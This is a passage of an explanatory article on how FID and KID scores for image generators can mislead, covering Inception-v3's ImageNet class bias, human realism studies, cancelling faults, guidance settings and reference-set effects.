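The last layer of Inception-v3 computes each class score as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Training therefore shaped the features almost directly to separate ImageNet's classes, and did nothing to preserve details that don't help with this.

The network still assigns every portrait to some class, typically an accessory such as a bow tie, a seat belt or a mortarboard. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) use the term "fringe features" for features that respond to such loosely fitting classes. They computed FID from the features and from the class scores at many stages of StyleGAN2's training to check how close the two are. The two sets of FIDs were almost perfectly correlated, though this might not hold for other kinds of generator.

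The exact weights of the network also affect FID. The same StyleGAN2 faces had an FID of 5.30 with the original TensorFlow version of Inception-v3 and 3.69 with the version that comes with PyTorch.

### Which parts of a portrait affect FID

FID compares sets, so it has no value for a single portrait. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues got around this by computing the means and covariances for 50,000 real faces and 49,999 StyleGAN2 faces, then adding one more generated face:

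1. Run the extra face through the network up to the 8×8 grid.
2. Update the means and covariances of the generated set and compute FID.
3. Calculate how strongly FID responds to a small change in each value on the grid. Square these sensitivities and average them over the 64 positions to get one weight per feature.
4. Multiply each feature's 8×8 map by its weight and add up the maps.

The result is a heat map of the areas that affect FID most. On FFHQ, these areas were usually outside the face and matched where the object in the top predicted class would be. The average over 50,000 generated faces showed the same pattern. On photographs of cats, for which ImageNet has several classes, the heat maps covered the animals much better, although background objects such as washbasins still had some effect.

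As a check, the researchers added random noise to either the more sensitive half of each image or the other half. Noise in the sensitive half raised FID more. The maps are coarse, since each cell covers 32×32 pixels of a 256-pixel portrait. They also show only the effect of small changes, so a gross fault such as a missing eye could still raise FID.

*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* made the same kind of map for other networks. ConvNeXt, a newer classifier trained on a larger version of ImageNet with more classes, had much the same problem as Inception-v3. CLIP's maps centred on features such as the eyes and lips, while DINOv2's usually covered the structure of the whole image.

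### Hats, skin and eyes

Editing one attribute at a time gives more direct evidence. In *F?D*, Kabra and Balakrishnan started with 1,427 artificial faces that all had light skin and short hair, and no hat, glasses, make-up or frown. They made edited copies for each of eight attributes, such as a hat, longer hair or wrinkles. From these they built pairs of 1,000-face sets in which the share of faces with the attribute differed by 0 to 100%. They measured the Fréchet distance between the two sets in each pair using features from six networks.

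In a second experiment, they heavily blurred one region at a time in real FFHQ photographs and measured the distance from the originals.

| Network | What it learned from | Strong effect on the distance | Little effect on the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet, with class labels | Hats | Skin texture, face shape, frowns, blurred eyes |
| SwAV | ImageNet, without labels | Hats | The same, and a blurred nose or mouth |
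| FairFace | Faces, with race, age and gender labels | Skin tone, hair length | Blurred eyes, nose or mouth |
| SwAV on FFHQ | FFHQ, without labels | Skin tone | Blurred eyes, nose or mouth |
| ArcFace | Faces, with identities | Skin tone, blurred eyes, nose or mouth | Blurred hair |
| CLIP | Images with captions | Every change tested | None |

SwAV was trained on ImageNet's photographs without their labels but still gave hats a large weight, so the choice of training photographs matters as well as the classes. Training on faces does not solve the problem either. The FairFace model was trained to predict gender, which correlates with hair length, and its features missed blurred eyes.

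Changing one attribute with a generator can change others too, so the edits do not perfectly isolate each attribute. A hat also covers more of the picture than the eyes do, so some difference in sensitivity is reasonable. But CLIP features registered every blurred region, including the small ones, so size alone does not explain why Inception features did not register the eyes.

The choice of features can also change which generator ranks first. In an earlier version of the paper, *F?D* (2023), StyleGAN2 ranked above the other popular face generators in every feature space except the one for recognising individuals.

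### Lower scores from the same faces

If FID depends heavily on accessories, picking generated portraits with the right accessories should lower it, even if the faces are no better. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested this with StyleGAN2 on FFHQ. They counted how many of 50,000 real photographs had each class as Inception's top prediction, then generated faces until every class had the same count, discarding any extras. FID fell from 5.30 to 4.70.

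Next they tried to match all the features at once. They generated 250,000 faces, gave each one a weight, and adjusted the weights to minimise the FID of the weighted set. They then drew 50,000 faces, using the weights as probabilities. Neither the generator nor the individual faces changed.

| Score on FFHQ | Random faces | Top classes matched | All features matched | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
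| FID | 5.30 | 4.70 | 1.78 | −66% |
| KID × 1,000 | 1.52 | not reported | 0.19 | −88% |
| KID with a Gaussian kernel × 1,000 | 0.67 | not reported | 0.08 | −88% |
| Fréchet distance, ResNet-50 | 6.11 | 5.59 | 3.85 | −37% |
| Fréchet distance, SwAV | 1.42 | 1.41 | 1.24 | −13% |
| Fréchet distance, CLIP | 2.76 | 2.74 | 2.64 | −4% |

KID fell by even more than FID, although the program minimised only FID. Part of this gap may come from FID's bias. Using a Gaussian kernel, which compares all moments, made no difference. On four other datasets, including cats, cars and dogs, FID fell by 42 to 72% and KID by 87 to 96%.

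The distance based on ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, fell by more than a third. The distances based on SwAV and CLIP, which did not learn from ImageNet's labels, fell much less.

By the same calculation from KID values as for the combined diffusion models, the means can account for at most 1.0 of the original 5.30 FID points. At least 2.5 points of the 3.5-point drop must therefore have come from the covariances, which depend partly on which features occur together.

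This fits a third experiment, in which the researchers matched how often each image's most likely classes occurred together. FID fell quickly even with only a few classes, and levelled off slightly above 1.78. Matching the same number of classes from the middle of each image's ranking had much less effect.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found no clear improvement in the images, although a 60% drop in FID would normally count as a breakthrough and be obvious to anyone looking at them. The faces with the largest weights and those with the smallest included realistic and visibly flawed images in roughly equal proportions. This judgment came from sample images, not a human study. Some of the drop may be justified, since a set with the right proportion of hats and ties does match the real photographs better. But it is hard to see why that should cause such a large drop when the faces are the same.

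### GANs that learn from an ImageNet classifier

A generator can also gain this advantage by accident. Projected FastGAN is a GAN whose discriminator uses features from EfficientNet, an ImageNet classifier, to tell real images from generated ones. Training therefore rewards the generator for reproducing the ImageNet-like details of its training photographs, which Inception features also register.

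Axel Sauer and his co-workers, who developed this method, had already run a human preference study on FFHQ. Despite a much better FID, their GAN tended to make worse and less varied faces than StyleGAN2. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues then compared versions of the two GANs with roughly equal FIDs and similar coverage of the real faces. Projected FastGAN's faces had many more distortions, and StyleGAN2 had a clearly better Fréchet distance on CLIP features. Kynkäänniemi's team did not report KID for this comparison, but it would probably have the same weakness.

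"The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance" still treats FID as dependable for following a single training run or adjusting a generator's settings. Comparing generators with different architectures or training methods is riskier, because one may be better at reproducing fringe features.

### A real-or-fake test with 1,036 people

*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023), the largest human study of these scores, tested 41 generators on four datasets, with 1,036 paid participants and more than 207,000 responses. Each test covered one generator and had at least 25 participants. After 40 practice images, each participant judged 200 images, half of them real, and was told the correct answer after each one. The error rate is the share of wrong answers, so a higher rate means more realistic images, and 50% would mean that people were guessing.

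The table shows the nine generators trained on FFHQ. Six are GANs. The other three are a latent diffusion model; Unleashing Transformers, which is based on a transformer; and Efficient-vdVAE, a variational autoencoder, which is an older type of generator.

| Generator | FID | Human error rate | Fréchet distance, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleNAT | 2.11 | 29.9% | 229 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 2.26 | 16.0% | 240 |
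| StyleSwin | 2.89 | 18.0% | 303 |
| InsGen | 3.46 | 25.5% | 436 |
| Projected GAN | 3.46 | 12.0% | 592 |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | 5.30 | 21.5% | 515 |
| Latent diffusion model | 8.11 | 18.6% | 227 |
| Unleashing Transformers | 9.02 | 17.3% | 393 |
| Efficient-vdVAE | 34.88 | 8.8% | 514 |

InsGen and Projected GAN have the same FID, but people confused InsGen's images with real ones about twice as often as Projected GAN's. StyleGAN-XL, which like Projected GAN used ImageNet pre-training, ranked second by FID and seventh by human error rate. Both results support the explanation for the FastGAN case.

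The latent diffusion model ranked seventh by FID, fourth by error rate and first with DINOv2 features. It would also rank seventh by the published FIDs.

KID did not help, because it ranked the generators in essentially the same order as the Fréchet distance within each feature space. With DINOv2 features, KID's cubic kernel also put the latent diffusion model first and, apart from one tie, ordered all nine generators the same way. Changing the features, by contrast, moved the diffusion model by six places in this study.

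Razafindralambo and colleagues cite the study as evidence that FID underestimates diffusion models on FFHQ. For faces, the evidence comes from a single diffusion model, and the study found no significant difference in error rate between GANs and diffusion models on FFHQ. The evidence is stronger for other images. On bedroom photographs, *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* measured nearly the same FID for a Projected GAN (2.23) and a diffusion model called ADM (2.20). The error rate was 14.2% for the GAN and 38.7% for ADM, and the DINOv2 distances were 636 and 60.

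DINOv2 features did not bring the overall ranking of face generators closer to human judgement. The nine generators form 36 pairs. FID orders 24 of these the same way as the error rates do, and the DINOv2 distance orders 23 that way. For example, InsGen and StyleGAN2-ADA had the second- and third-highest error rates but ranked only sixth and eighth by DINOv2 distance.

Diversity may explain part of this, because the error rate measures only realism. Recall is the share of real images that lie close to at least one generated image in feature space. With DINOv2 features, it was 13% for InsGen and 6% for StyleGAN2-ADA, compared with 44% for the latent diffusion model. The error rates are also uncertain by one or two percentage points, so the order of the generators with rates between 16% and 19% could easily be due to chance.

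Human judgement is also biased. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that people tend to rate images with more attractive faces as better, even when their fidelity is equal or lower. This matters more when people are asked which image they prefer than when they are asked which is real. The 2023 study checked whether people tend to call unusual faces fake, and found no such tendency for the real FFHQ photographs.

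### Since 2023

Several researchers have since proposed replacements. *Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, 2024) combines CLIP features with an unbiased distance that does not assume a Gaussian distribution. *Anomaly Score* (Hwang, 2024) proposes another measure and reports that it agrees well with human perception of the same nine FFHQ generators.

Papers still commonly report FID against FFHQ. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026), a paper on reducing social bias in diffusion models, uses it to check image quality. *Exploring and Exploiting Stability in Latent Flow Matching* (2026) also reports FID on FFHQ. For ImageNet, it adds a Fréchet distance on CLIP features because Inception was trained on ImageNet, which could bias FID. The two metrics gave largely consistent results.

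*BAFIS* (2026), a study of occupational bias, compared images from five text-to-image models with FFHQ. The FIDs ranged from 77, for DALL-E 3, to 106. Even Efficient-vdVAE, whose images few participants in the 2023 study mistook for real, had an FID of 35. Pictures of people in different occupations probably differ from FFHQ portraits in clothing, framing and background, which could account for much of the distance. The high FIDs are therefore weak evidence that the faces are unrealistic.

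FID and KID can also be low when generated faces differ from the training faces. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) reports that both scores settled at small values as generators trained on CelebA. The share of generated faces with certain attributes still differed from the share in the training data by more than sampling error could explain.

### Glasses and skin texture

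In *Beyond FID*, Nierula, Melnik and colleagues (2026) tested how well FID tracks human judgement within a single training run. They trained a face generator called CGS-GAN on a cleaned version of FFHQ and saved 24 versions of it as FID fell from 20.84 to 4.68. Twenty participants each judged 1,440 images: 720 real photographs and 30 generated faces from each version. Participants saw each image for 350 milliseconds, then decided whether it was real or fake.

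Faces from versions with a lower FID passed as real more often. In the fitted model, each additional point of FID reduced the odds of a "real" answer by about 27%. People also recognised fakes faster when FID was high, which suggests they were more certain. Both results support the view that FID is reliable for following a training run.

Participants' judgements varied a lot. Their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they disagreed most about the best versions.

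The researchers then looked at faces for which FID and the participants disagreed. Some faces from versions with a low FID seemed fake because of badly formed glasses or irregular skin texture, while well-formed glasses made some faces from versions with a higher FID pass as real. Other faces looked plausible overall but had something subtly wrong around the eyes. Nierula and colleagues conclude that FID systematically misses such local faults, and they attribute this to the Inception features.

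The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the overall trend. The study gave each face the FID of the version that made it, so all 30 faces from one version had the same score, whether they were good or bad. This would be true even if FID used perfect features. The examples of glasses and skin also come from looking at selected images, and the study did not compute KID or try other features. Kabra and Balakrishnan's edited faces are better evidence about skin, because changing the skin texture of a whole set hardly affected the Inception distance.

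## Why over-smoothed and over-saturated images can go unnoticed

Generated images can be smoother or more vivid than real photographs and still get good FID and KID scores. The Inception features may barely change with the fault, opposite faults in different images may cancel out, or the fault may come with a gain in variety that offsets its effect on the scores. A better network could fix the first problem, but the other two come from how the scores are calculated, so they can occur with any features.

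### Features that barely change

A photograph of a school bus keeps the label "school bus" if its colours are a little stronger or its details a little softer. Training on such labels therefore rewards a network for ignoring these differences. Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions*, describe this as a mismatch of aims, because people are sensitive to texture and sharpness. They divide the information in an image's features into two parts:

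information about content and appearance = information about content + information about appearance once the content is known

Training a network for recognition increases the information its features carry about content and tends to reduce the information they carry about appearance. Some colour information should survive because it helps to distinguish lemons from oranges, which are separate ImageNet classes, but an orange that is 10% too vivid still has the same label.

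Jia and colleagues also point out that features can never contain more information about an image's quality than the image itself. This is true of anything computed from an image. It is a reason to expect some information to be lost, but the loss could in principle be any size, including zero.

Researchers describe the role of texture in opposite ways. *Compound Frechet Inception Distance for Quality Assessment of GAN Created Images* (2021) argues that FID ignores texture because it uses only the network's high-level features. *Adversarial score matching and improved sampling for image generation* (2020) cites evidence that convolutional networks, which include Inception-v3, rely too much on texture. Both could be right about different textures, since the difference between fur and feathers helps with classification but skin pores do not separate any two ImageNet classes. This would fit Kabra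 and Balakrishnan's finding that changing the skin texture of a set of faces hardly affects the Inception distance.

Replacing Inception-v3 with another classifier may not help. Jung and Keuper (2021) tried other image classification networks in *Internalized Biases in Fréchet Inception Distance* and found that this only changed which biases affected the ranking of GANs.

The averaging step at the end of the network can hide local faults even if earlier layers respond to them. Suppose a feature measures fine texture and has the value 2 at all 64 positions of a real portrait. In a generated portrait, it is 4 in the half with over-sharpened hair and 0 in the half with waxy skin. The average is 2 for both portraits. If the only fault is a smooth cheek covering four positions, where the feature is 0, the average falls only from 2 to 1.875.

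Jia and colleagues argue that distances based on CLIP and DINO features have the same weakness, since they too compress each image into a single list of numbers. But this compression doesn't necessarily hide a local fault, because CLIP features registered every blurred region in Kabra and Balakrishnan's experiment, including the eyes.

### What resizing removes

Some of the missing texture never reaches the network. *ReGain* (2026), a paper on generating pictures of a particular subject, measures fine detail with the high-band fraction. A Fourier transform breaks an image down into wave patterns, from broad to fine, and gives the power of each one. The high-band fraction is the share of the total power in patterns above a quarter of the Nyquist frequency, the highest frequency a pixel grid can show. These patterns repeat at least once every eight pixels. The total leaves out the image's average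 brightness, which would otherwise dominate it.

Over-smoothing lowers an image's high-band fraction. But shrinking a face from 1,024 to 299 pixels a side removes every pattern that repeats more often than about once every seven pixels, which covers most of that band. Two portraits that differ only in this detail are therefore almost identical when they reach Inception-v3.

Oversaturation survives resizing because it affects broad areas of colour. When Song and Lai removed the fine-scale part of a diffusion model's estimates at every sampling step, the images lost some detail but were still oversaturated. They suggest that the problem arises in regions where the broad colours change little from one step to the next, so that small adjustments in the same direction add up and guidance multiplies them until the colours reach their limits. In other regions, the adjustments vary more and partly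 cancel out. If FID and KID barely respond to oversaturation, the reason must lie in the network or the arithmetic.

### Strong blur raises both scores

Inception features do respond to large changes in sharpness. In Bińkowski and colleagues' disturbance tests on CelebA and CIFAR-10, FID and KID both responded to increasing blur. Jayasumana and colleagues do not find this surprising, because Inception-v3 was trained on photographs without extreme alterations, so its training did little to make it insensitive to heavy blur or noise.

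This is an easy test, though, because the filter softens every part of every image. The features of all the images therefore tend to shift in similar ways, and the shifts do not cancel. Enlarging the CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 299 pixels for the network also widens the blur, from a standard deviation of one pixel to about nine. Shrinking a 1,024-pixel portrait to 299 pixels would reduce the same blur to about 0.3 pixels, and the resizing already averages over more than three of the original pixels in each direction.

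Over-smoothed portraits are a harder case because the outlines stay crisp and only some areas lose their texture. In Kabra and Balakrishnan's experiment, blurring only the eyes had very little effect compared with blurring the whole face. The blur suspected in the averaged CIFAR-10 diffusion models, where FID rose by only 0.19, would also be much milder than that in these tests.

Some smoothing even improves FID. *Adversarial score matching and improved sampling for image generation* describes a type of generator, closely related to diffusion models, that tends to leave imperceptible noise in its images. An extra denoising step at the end improved FID but worsened the Inception Score. The paper attributes the worse score to the denoiser disturbing textures that help distinguish classes, and recommends against using the Inception Score for these models. Alternatively, the step may have improved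 the images by removing noise and harmed them by removing some real texture, with FID reflecting only the net effect.

### Opposite faults that cancel

FID and KID compare averages over whole sets of images, so a fault in one half of a set can hide the opposite fault in the other half. Suppose a feature measures saturation and is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in real photographs. A generator makes half of its images too dull and half too vivid. Within each half the feature is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.6, and its mean is −0.8 in the dull half and 0.8 in the vivid half.

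| Moment | Real images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | ½ × (−0.8) + ½ × 0.8 = 0 |
| Average square | 1 | 0.8² + 0.6² = 1 |
| Average cube | 0 | 0, because the halves mirror each other |
| Average fourth power | 3 | 0.8⁴ + 6 × 0.8² × 0.6² + 3 × 0.6⁴ = 2.18 |

The first three moments match, so FID and KID are both zero. The distributions differ in the fourth moment, so raising the exponent in KID's kernel from 3 to 4 would give a distance of (3 − 2.18)², or about 0.67.

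The difference is also visible in the images. The generator makes too few images with ordinary colours, since 23% of its images have a value between −0.4 and 0.4, compared with about 31% of the real photographs. It also makes too few with extreme colours, since only 2.3% of its images lie beyond −2 or 2, compared with 4.6% of the real photographs.

The halves do not have to balance exactly for the scores to be low:

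| Generated images | FID | KID |
|---|---|---|
| All vivid | 0.80 | 3.81 |
| 60% vivid, 40% dull | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 50% vivid, 50% dull | 0 | 0 |

With a 60/40 split, FID is about 97% lower than when all the images are vivid, even though every image still comes from a faulty group. This could happen with a text-to-image model that makes portraits too vivid and landscapes too dull. Errors in smoothness could cancel in the same way if skin and sky are too smooth while hair and grass are too sharp.

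Exact cancellation is much less likely across all 2,048 features. A feature might respond to vivid colours but stay at zero for dull ones, so the vivid half of the images would change its average and the dull half would not. The averages of products of features would also have to match. The example shows only that cancellation is possible.

In experiments, FID does fail to detect that a distribution has two or more clusters. Jayasumana and colleagues started with four identical Gaussians in two dimensions and gradually moved them apart, keeping the overall mean and covariance fixed. The Fréchet distance from the starting point was zero at every step, while an MMD with a Gaussian kernel rose from 0 to 244.9 on the paper's scale. If the four clusters are placed symmetrically, like the corners of a square, the third moments also match and the cubic kernel gives zero too.

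Chen similarly built an artificial distribution with two clusters and the same mean and covariance as the Inception features of real CIFAR-10 images. With 2,000 images per set, its FID was 24.5, compared with 24.3 for two sets of real images. With 25,000, the values were 2.00 and 1.99. Collecting more images does not reveal the difference, because the true FID is zero.

### A gain in variety that offsets a fault

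Each score is a single total, so it can improve when one property gets worse, provided another gets better by more. Suppose a feature measures sharpness and again has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in real photographs. A generator's images are sharp enough on average but too alike. After further training, they are more varied but softer:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | −0.3 |
| Standard deviation | 0.6 | 0.9 |
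| FID, part from the mean | 0 | 0.09 |
| FID, part from the spread | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| **FID** | **0.16** | **0.10** |
| **KID** | **1.23** | **0.87** |

Both scores improve even though the typical image is less sharp. They are correct as measures of overall distance, because the second distribution is closer to the real one. The loss of sharpness is visible only when FID is split into its two parts.

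Kabra and Balakrishnan found a related effect in their edited faces. As the share of faces with a given attribute differed more between two sets, the sets' means moved apart, but the faces within each set also became more alike. The part of FID that comes from the means rose while the part from the spreads fell, so the total changed less than it would have from the means alone. Each set had only 1,000 faces, so some of the fall in the spread part may reflect FID's sampling bias, which is smaller for less varied sets.

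### Distortions under which FID improves

Jayasumana and colleagues found that FID can improve when images become visibly worse. They used images from Muse, a text-to-image model, and a network called VQGAN, which converts an image into a grid of tokens and back. Each token stands for an entry in a fixed list of learned visual patterns. The experiment had three steps:

1. Convert each generated image into tokens.
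2. Replace each token with a random one with a probability of, for example, 20%.
3. Convert the tokens back into an image and compute FID against 30,000 COCO photographs.

At a probability of 20%, FID for the Muse images fell from 21.40 to 18.02, an improvement of about 16%, although the examples in the paper are clearly distorted. The team found the same pattern with images from Stable Diffusion, another text-to-image model. CMMD, a kernel distance on CLIP features, rose from 0.721 to 1.190 for the Muse images. Resizing probably doesn't explain these results, because the team used the antialiased method that Parmar and colleagues recommend.

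One possible explanation is that Muse's images had too little variety and the random tokens added some. That would have moved the covariances closer to those of the real photographs, which could have outweighed the damage to individual images. Separate values for the two parts of FID would help test this, but the paper reports only the total.

The team also distorted real COCO photographs and compared them with the clean originals. FID again improved over the first few levels of distortion. Added variety doesn't explain this as easily, because the photographs already had the right variety. Converting an image into tokens and back might smooth it slightly, and random tokens might then restore some fine texture, but this is speculation.

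The contrast with Gaussian blur suggests that the kind of damage matters as well as the amount. Blur removes detail from every image, while random tokens replace parts of the image with other learned patterns, so the resulting features may be closer to those of ordinary photographs.

### Similar scores at opposite guidance settings

Swapping the real and generated sets does not change FID or KID, so neither score can show whether the generated images vary too much or too little. When Chen moved the features of 2,500 real images 20% closer to their mean, FID was nearly the same as when Chen moved them 10% further from it.

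Guidance produces both kinds of error in a single model. Chen tested DiT-XL/2, a transformer-based diffusion model, with 500 images for each of six ImageNet classes. The table shows only class 910. Here and in the remaining experiments, a guidance setting of 1 means no guidance. Precision, the counterpart of recall, is the share of generated images that lie close to at least one real image in feature space.

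| Guidance | FID | KID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121.0 | 0.0467 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 76.4 | 0.0087 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 92.0 | 0.0322 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 121.3 | 0.0567 | 0.77 | 0.11 |

FID is almost identical at guidance settings 1 and 8, but the images have opposite problems. At 1, which means no guidance, most images are unlike any real photograph of the class. At 8, most are close to a real photograph, but they cover only about a ninth of the variety in the real photographs. KID is 21% higher at 8 than at 1, so it separates the two settings, but it does not show what is wrong with either.

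When Chen combined the six classes, both FID and KID were best at a guidance setting of 2. In two of the classes, FID was best at 2 but KID was best without guidance. In class 370, FID fell from 42.6 to 37.4 between settings 1 and 2, while KID rose from 0.0153 to 0.0176. With only 500 images and one batch per setting, such small gaps may be due to chance or to FID's bias.

In all six classes, Chen's signed measure of spread showed too much variety without guidance and too little at guidance levels of 2, 4 and 8. Even the setting with the lowest FID or KID therefore produced too little variety.

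The pattern was similar for SiT-XL/2, a related model that Chen tested at guidance settings up to 16. In class 10, FID fell from 41 without guidance to 22 at setting 2, then rose to 34, 43 and 49 as guidance increased. In class 910, FID was lower, and therefore better, at setting 16 (107.2) than without guidance (125.8), even though the images at setting 16 had too little variety.

Truncation, a similar control for GANs, restricts the generator's random inputs to more typical values. Even without truncation, images from BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet, varied too little, with 82% of the real images' total feature variance. Mild truncation lowered this to 79%, yet FID improved from 90.0 to 88.7, while KID worsened from 0.0075 to 0.0108. Chen used only 450 images per set, so FID's bias towards less varied images may have contributed to its improvement.

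A severe loss of variety is easier to detect. Chen also applied truncation to StyleGAN2-ADA on FFHQ and compared the results with untruncated faces from the same generator. As truncation increased, FID rose from 5.97 to 57.89 and KID from about zero to 0.046.

### Saturation measured beside FID

Sadat and colleagues measured colour, which Chen's experiments did not. They compared ordinary guidance with their modified version, which damps the saturating part of the guidance step. Each cell below shows the value for ordinary guidance first, then the value for the modified version.

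| Model and guidance setting | FID | Recall | Saturation | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S, 4 | 10.42 → 6.49 | 0.48 → 0.62 | 0.46 → 0.33 | 0.27 → 0.21 |
| EDM2-XXL, 2 | 8.65 → 4.94 | 0.57 → 0.67 | 0.37 → 0.31 | 0.23 → 0.21 |
| DiT-XL/2, 4 | 19.14 → 9.34 | 0.35 → 0.56 | 0.37 → 0.30 | 0.25 → 0.20 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, 10 | 27.53 → 22.21 | 0.41 → 0.49 | 0.36 → 0.27 | 0.27 → 0.22 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, 15 | 26.29 → 25.35 | 0.49 → 0.50 | 0.28 → 0.18 | 0.24 → 0.17 |

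Across the five models, the improvement in FID follows the gain in variety, measured by recall, more closely than the change in colour. Everything improves together in the first four rows, but Stable Diffusion XL suggests that FID isn't responding to colour. Its saturation fell by more than a third and its contrast by almost as much, but its recall hardly changed and its FID improved by less than 4%. DiT-XL/2 had a smaller drop in saturation but the largest gain in recall, and its FID fell by half. Five models are too few to establish this pattern, especially as they differ in many other ways.

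Sadat and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time with EDM2-S, which gives a cleaner comparison.

| Version | FID | Recall | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 6.49 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Without damping of the saturating part | 6.63 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Without a limit on the size of the guidance step | 7.93 | 0.56 | 0.34 |

Removing the damping raised saturation by 0.04 but FID by only 0.14, while removing the size limit raised saturation by only 0.01 but FID by 1.44. The damping is almost purely a colour adjustment, because in the paper's example images the saturating part alone made the colours stronger and changed little else. The 0.14 rise in FID is about 2%, five times the variation that Dufour and colleagues found between batches from one model. FID therefore probably responded to the extra saturation, but weakly, and some of the rise may come from the slightly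 lower recall.

Song and Lai measured KID as well, using COCO. These are their results for ordinary guidance:

| Model | Guidance | FID | KID | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 5 | 37.45 | 0.0082 | 0.32 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 10 | 37.36 | 0.0075 | 0.35 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 15 | 39.85 | 0.0089 | 0.39 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 5 | 91.35 | 0.0457 | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 10 | 96.35 | 0.0490 | 0.34 |
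| Stable Diffusion XL | 15 | 112.68 | 0.0626 | 0.39 |

With Stable Diffusion 2.1, raising guidance from 5 to 10 increased saturation while both scores improved slightly. With Stable Diffusion XL, the same change increased saturation by the same amount and both scores got worse. The rise in saturation alone therefore does not determine how FID and KID change. (The FIDs are not comparable with those of Sadat and colleagues, who measured 26.29 for Stable Diffusion XL at a setting of 15.)

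Attempts to reduce saturation also gave mixed results. Song and Lai's method lowered the saturation of Stable Diffusion 2.1 images from 0.32 to 0.30 at a setting of 5, but FID rose to 38.70 and KID to 0.0099. For Stable Diffusion XL at a setting of 15, their method scored better than that of Sadat and colleagues on both FID (94.20 against 105.83) and KID (0.0473 against 0.0579), although its images were slightly more saturated.

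Both papers treat lower saturation as better, but their tables do not include the saturation of real photographs, so a value of 0.18 could be closer to reality than 0.28 or could be too low. Average saturation can also hide opposite faults, as FID can, because a set of dull and vivid images may have the right average. Sadat and colleagues partly addressed this by plotting the distributions of colour and saturation values for 100 images from each method and 100 real ImageNet photographs. Ordinary guidance produced spikes at the extreme values, and the modified version was closer to the real photographs.

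Guidance also changes composition, variety and how well images match the prompt, so these experiments cannot fully isolate the effect of colour. A more direct test would increase the saturation of real photographs by known amounts and compute FID and KID at each level. The six disturbances in the original FID tests included noise, blur and swirls, but no change of colour.

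## When a lower score does not mean better images

If better pictures are less like the reference set, FID and KID rise as the pictures improve. Training a generator on the score itself can lower the score through changes that make the pictures look worse.

### More sampling steps and a worse FID

A diffusion model usually makes cleaner images when it takes more sampling steps, because the numerical errors are smaller. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) tested whether FID also improves. They ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 15 to 50 steps and the same guidance, generating one image for every image in each of six reference sets. They measured each image's quality with ImageReward, a network trained to predict which generated pictures people prefer.

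ImageReward generally rose with the number of steps, but FID moved in different directions depending on the reference set.

| Reference set | Contents | Log-density | Effective rank | FID with more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ | Celebrity faces | −2.36 | 1,220 | Falls |
| FFHQ | Faces from Flickr | −2.48 | 1,243 | Falls |
| COCO | Everyday scenes | −2.67 | 1,337 | Rises |
| ImageNet | Objects and animals | −2.68 | 1,431 | Rises |
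| MJHQ-30K | Pictures from the generator Midjourney | −2.74 | 1,341 | Nearly flat |
| Flickr30K | Captioned photographs | −2.80 | 1,341 | Rises |

The two middle columns show how concentrated each reference set is in Inception's feature space. For the log-density, Lee and Pak measured the distance from each image to its 80th nearest neighbour, took the negative logarithm of each distance, and averaged the results over the set. A value of −2.36 corresponds to a typical distance of about 10.6, and −2.80 to about 16.4, so higher values mean a more tightly packed set.

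The effective rank estimates how many directions the features spread over. The program measures the spread along each of a set of perpendicular directions, divides each measurement by the total to get its share, and takes the exponential of the entropy of the shares. Two directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4.

Log-density accounted for 71% of the differences between datasets in how FID changed with the number of steps, and effective rank accounted for 66%. Lee and Pak also tested KID, for which the figures were 76% and 60%, and FD-DINOv2, the Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features, for which they were 83% and 84%. Replacing Inception-v3 or the Fréchet formula therefore does not remove the dependence on the reference set.

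It is less certain that concentration is the cause. There are only six datasets, and both measures mainly separate the two face datasets from the other four. MJHQ-30K is slightly more spread out than COCO on both measures, yet only COCO showed a clear rise in FID. Lee and Pak also point out that Stable Diffusion 1.5, the only generator they tested, may be better at some subjects than at others.

They offer a simple model of how concentration could matter. Suppose the real features have variance 1 in *r* of *D* directions and do not vary in the rest, and the generator adds noise of variance *λ*² in every direction. Then

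FID = *Dλ*² + 2*r*(1 − √(1 + *λ*²)) ≈ (*D* − *r*)*λ*²

With 2,048 directions and *λ* = 0.1, FID is 8.3 if *r* is 1,220 and 6.2 if *r* is 1,431. The same noise raises FID more for the concentrated set because noise adds most to FID in directions where the real images do not vary. But less noise always lowers FID in this model, so the model cannot explain why FID rose on COCO.

Precision, which measures realism, and recall, which measures variety, may explain the FID scores better. On the two face datasets, FID had an almost linear relationship with precision across the eight step settings (R² of 0.95 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect linear fit). On COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet, it followed recall more closely than precision (R² of 0.83 to 0.95). When the reference set is very varied, a small loss of variety may therefore worsen FID even if realism improves.

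Lee and Pak recommend using FID with concentrated datasets such as FFHQ. This would avoid the reversal but introduce another weakness, because Inception features respond weakly to eyes and skin texture.

### The direction that carries most of the rise

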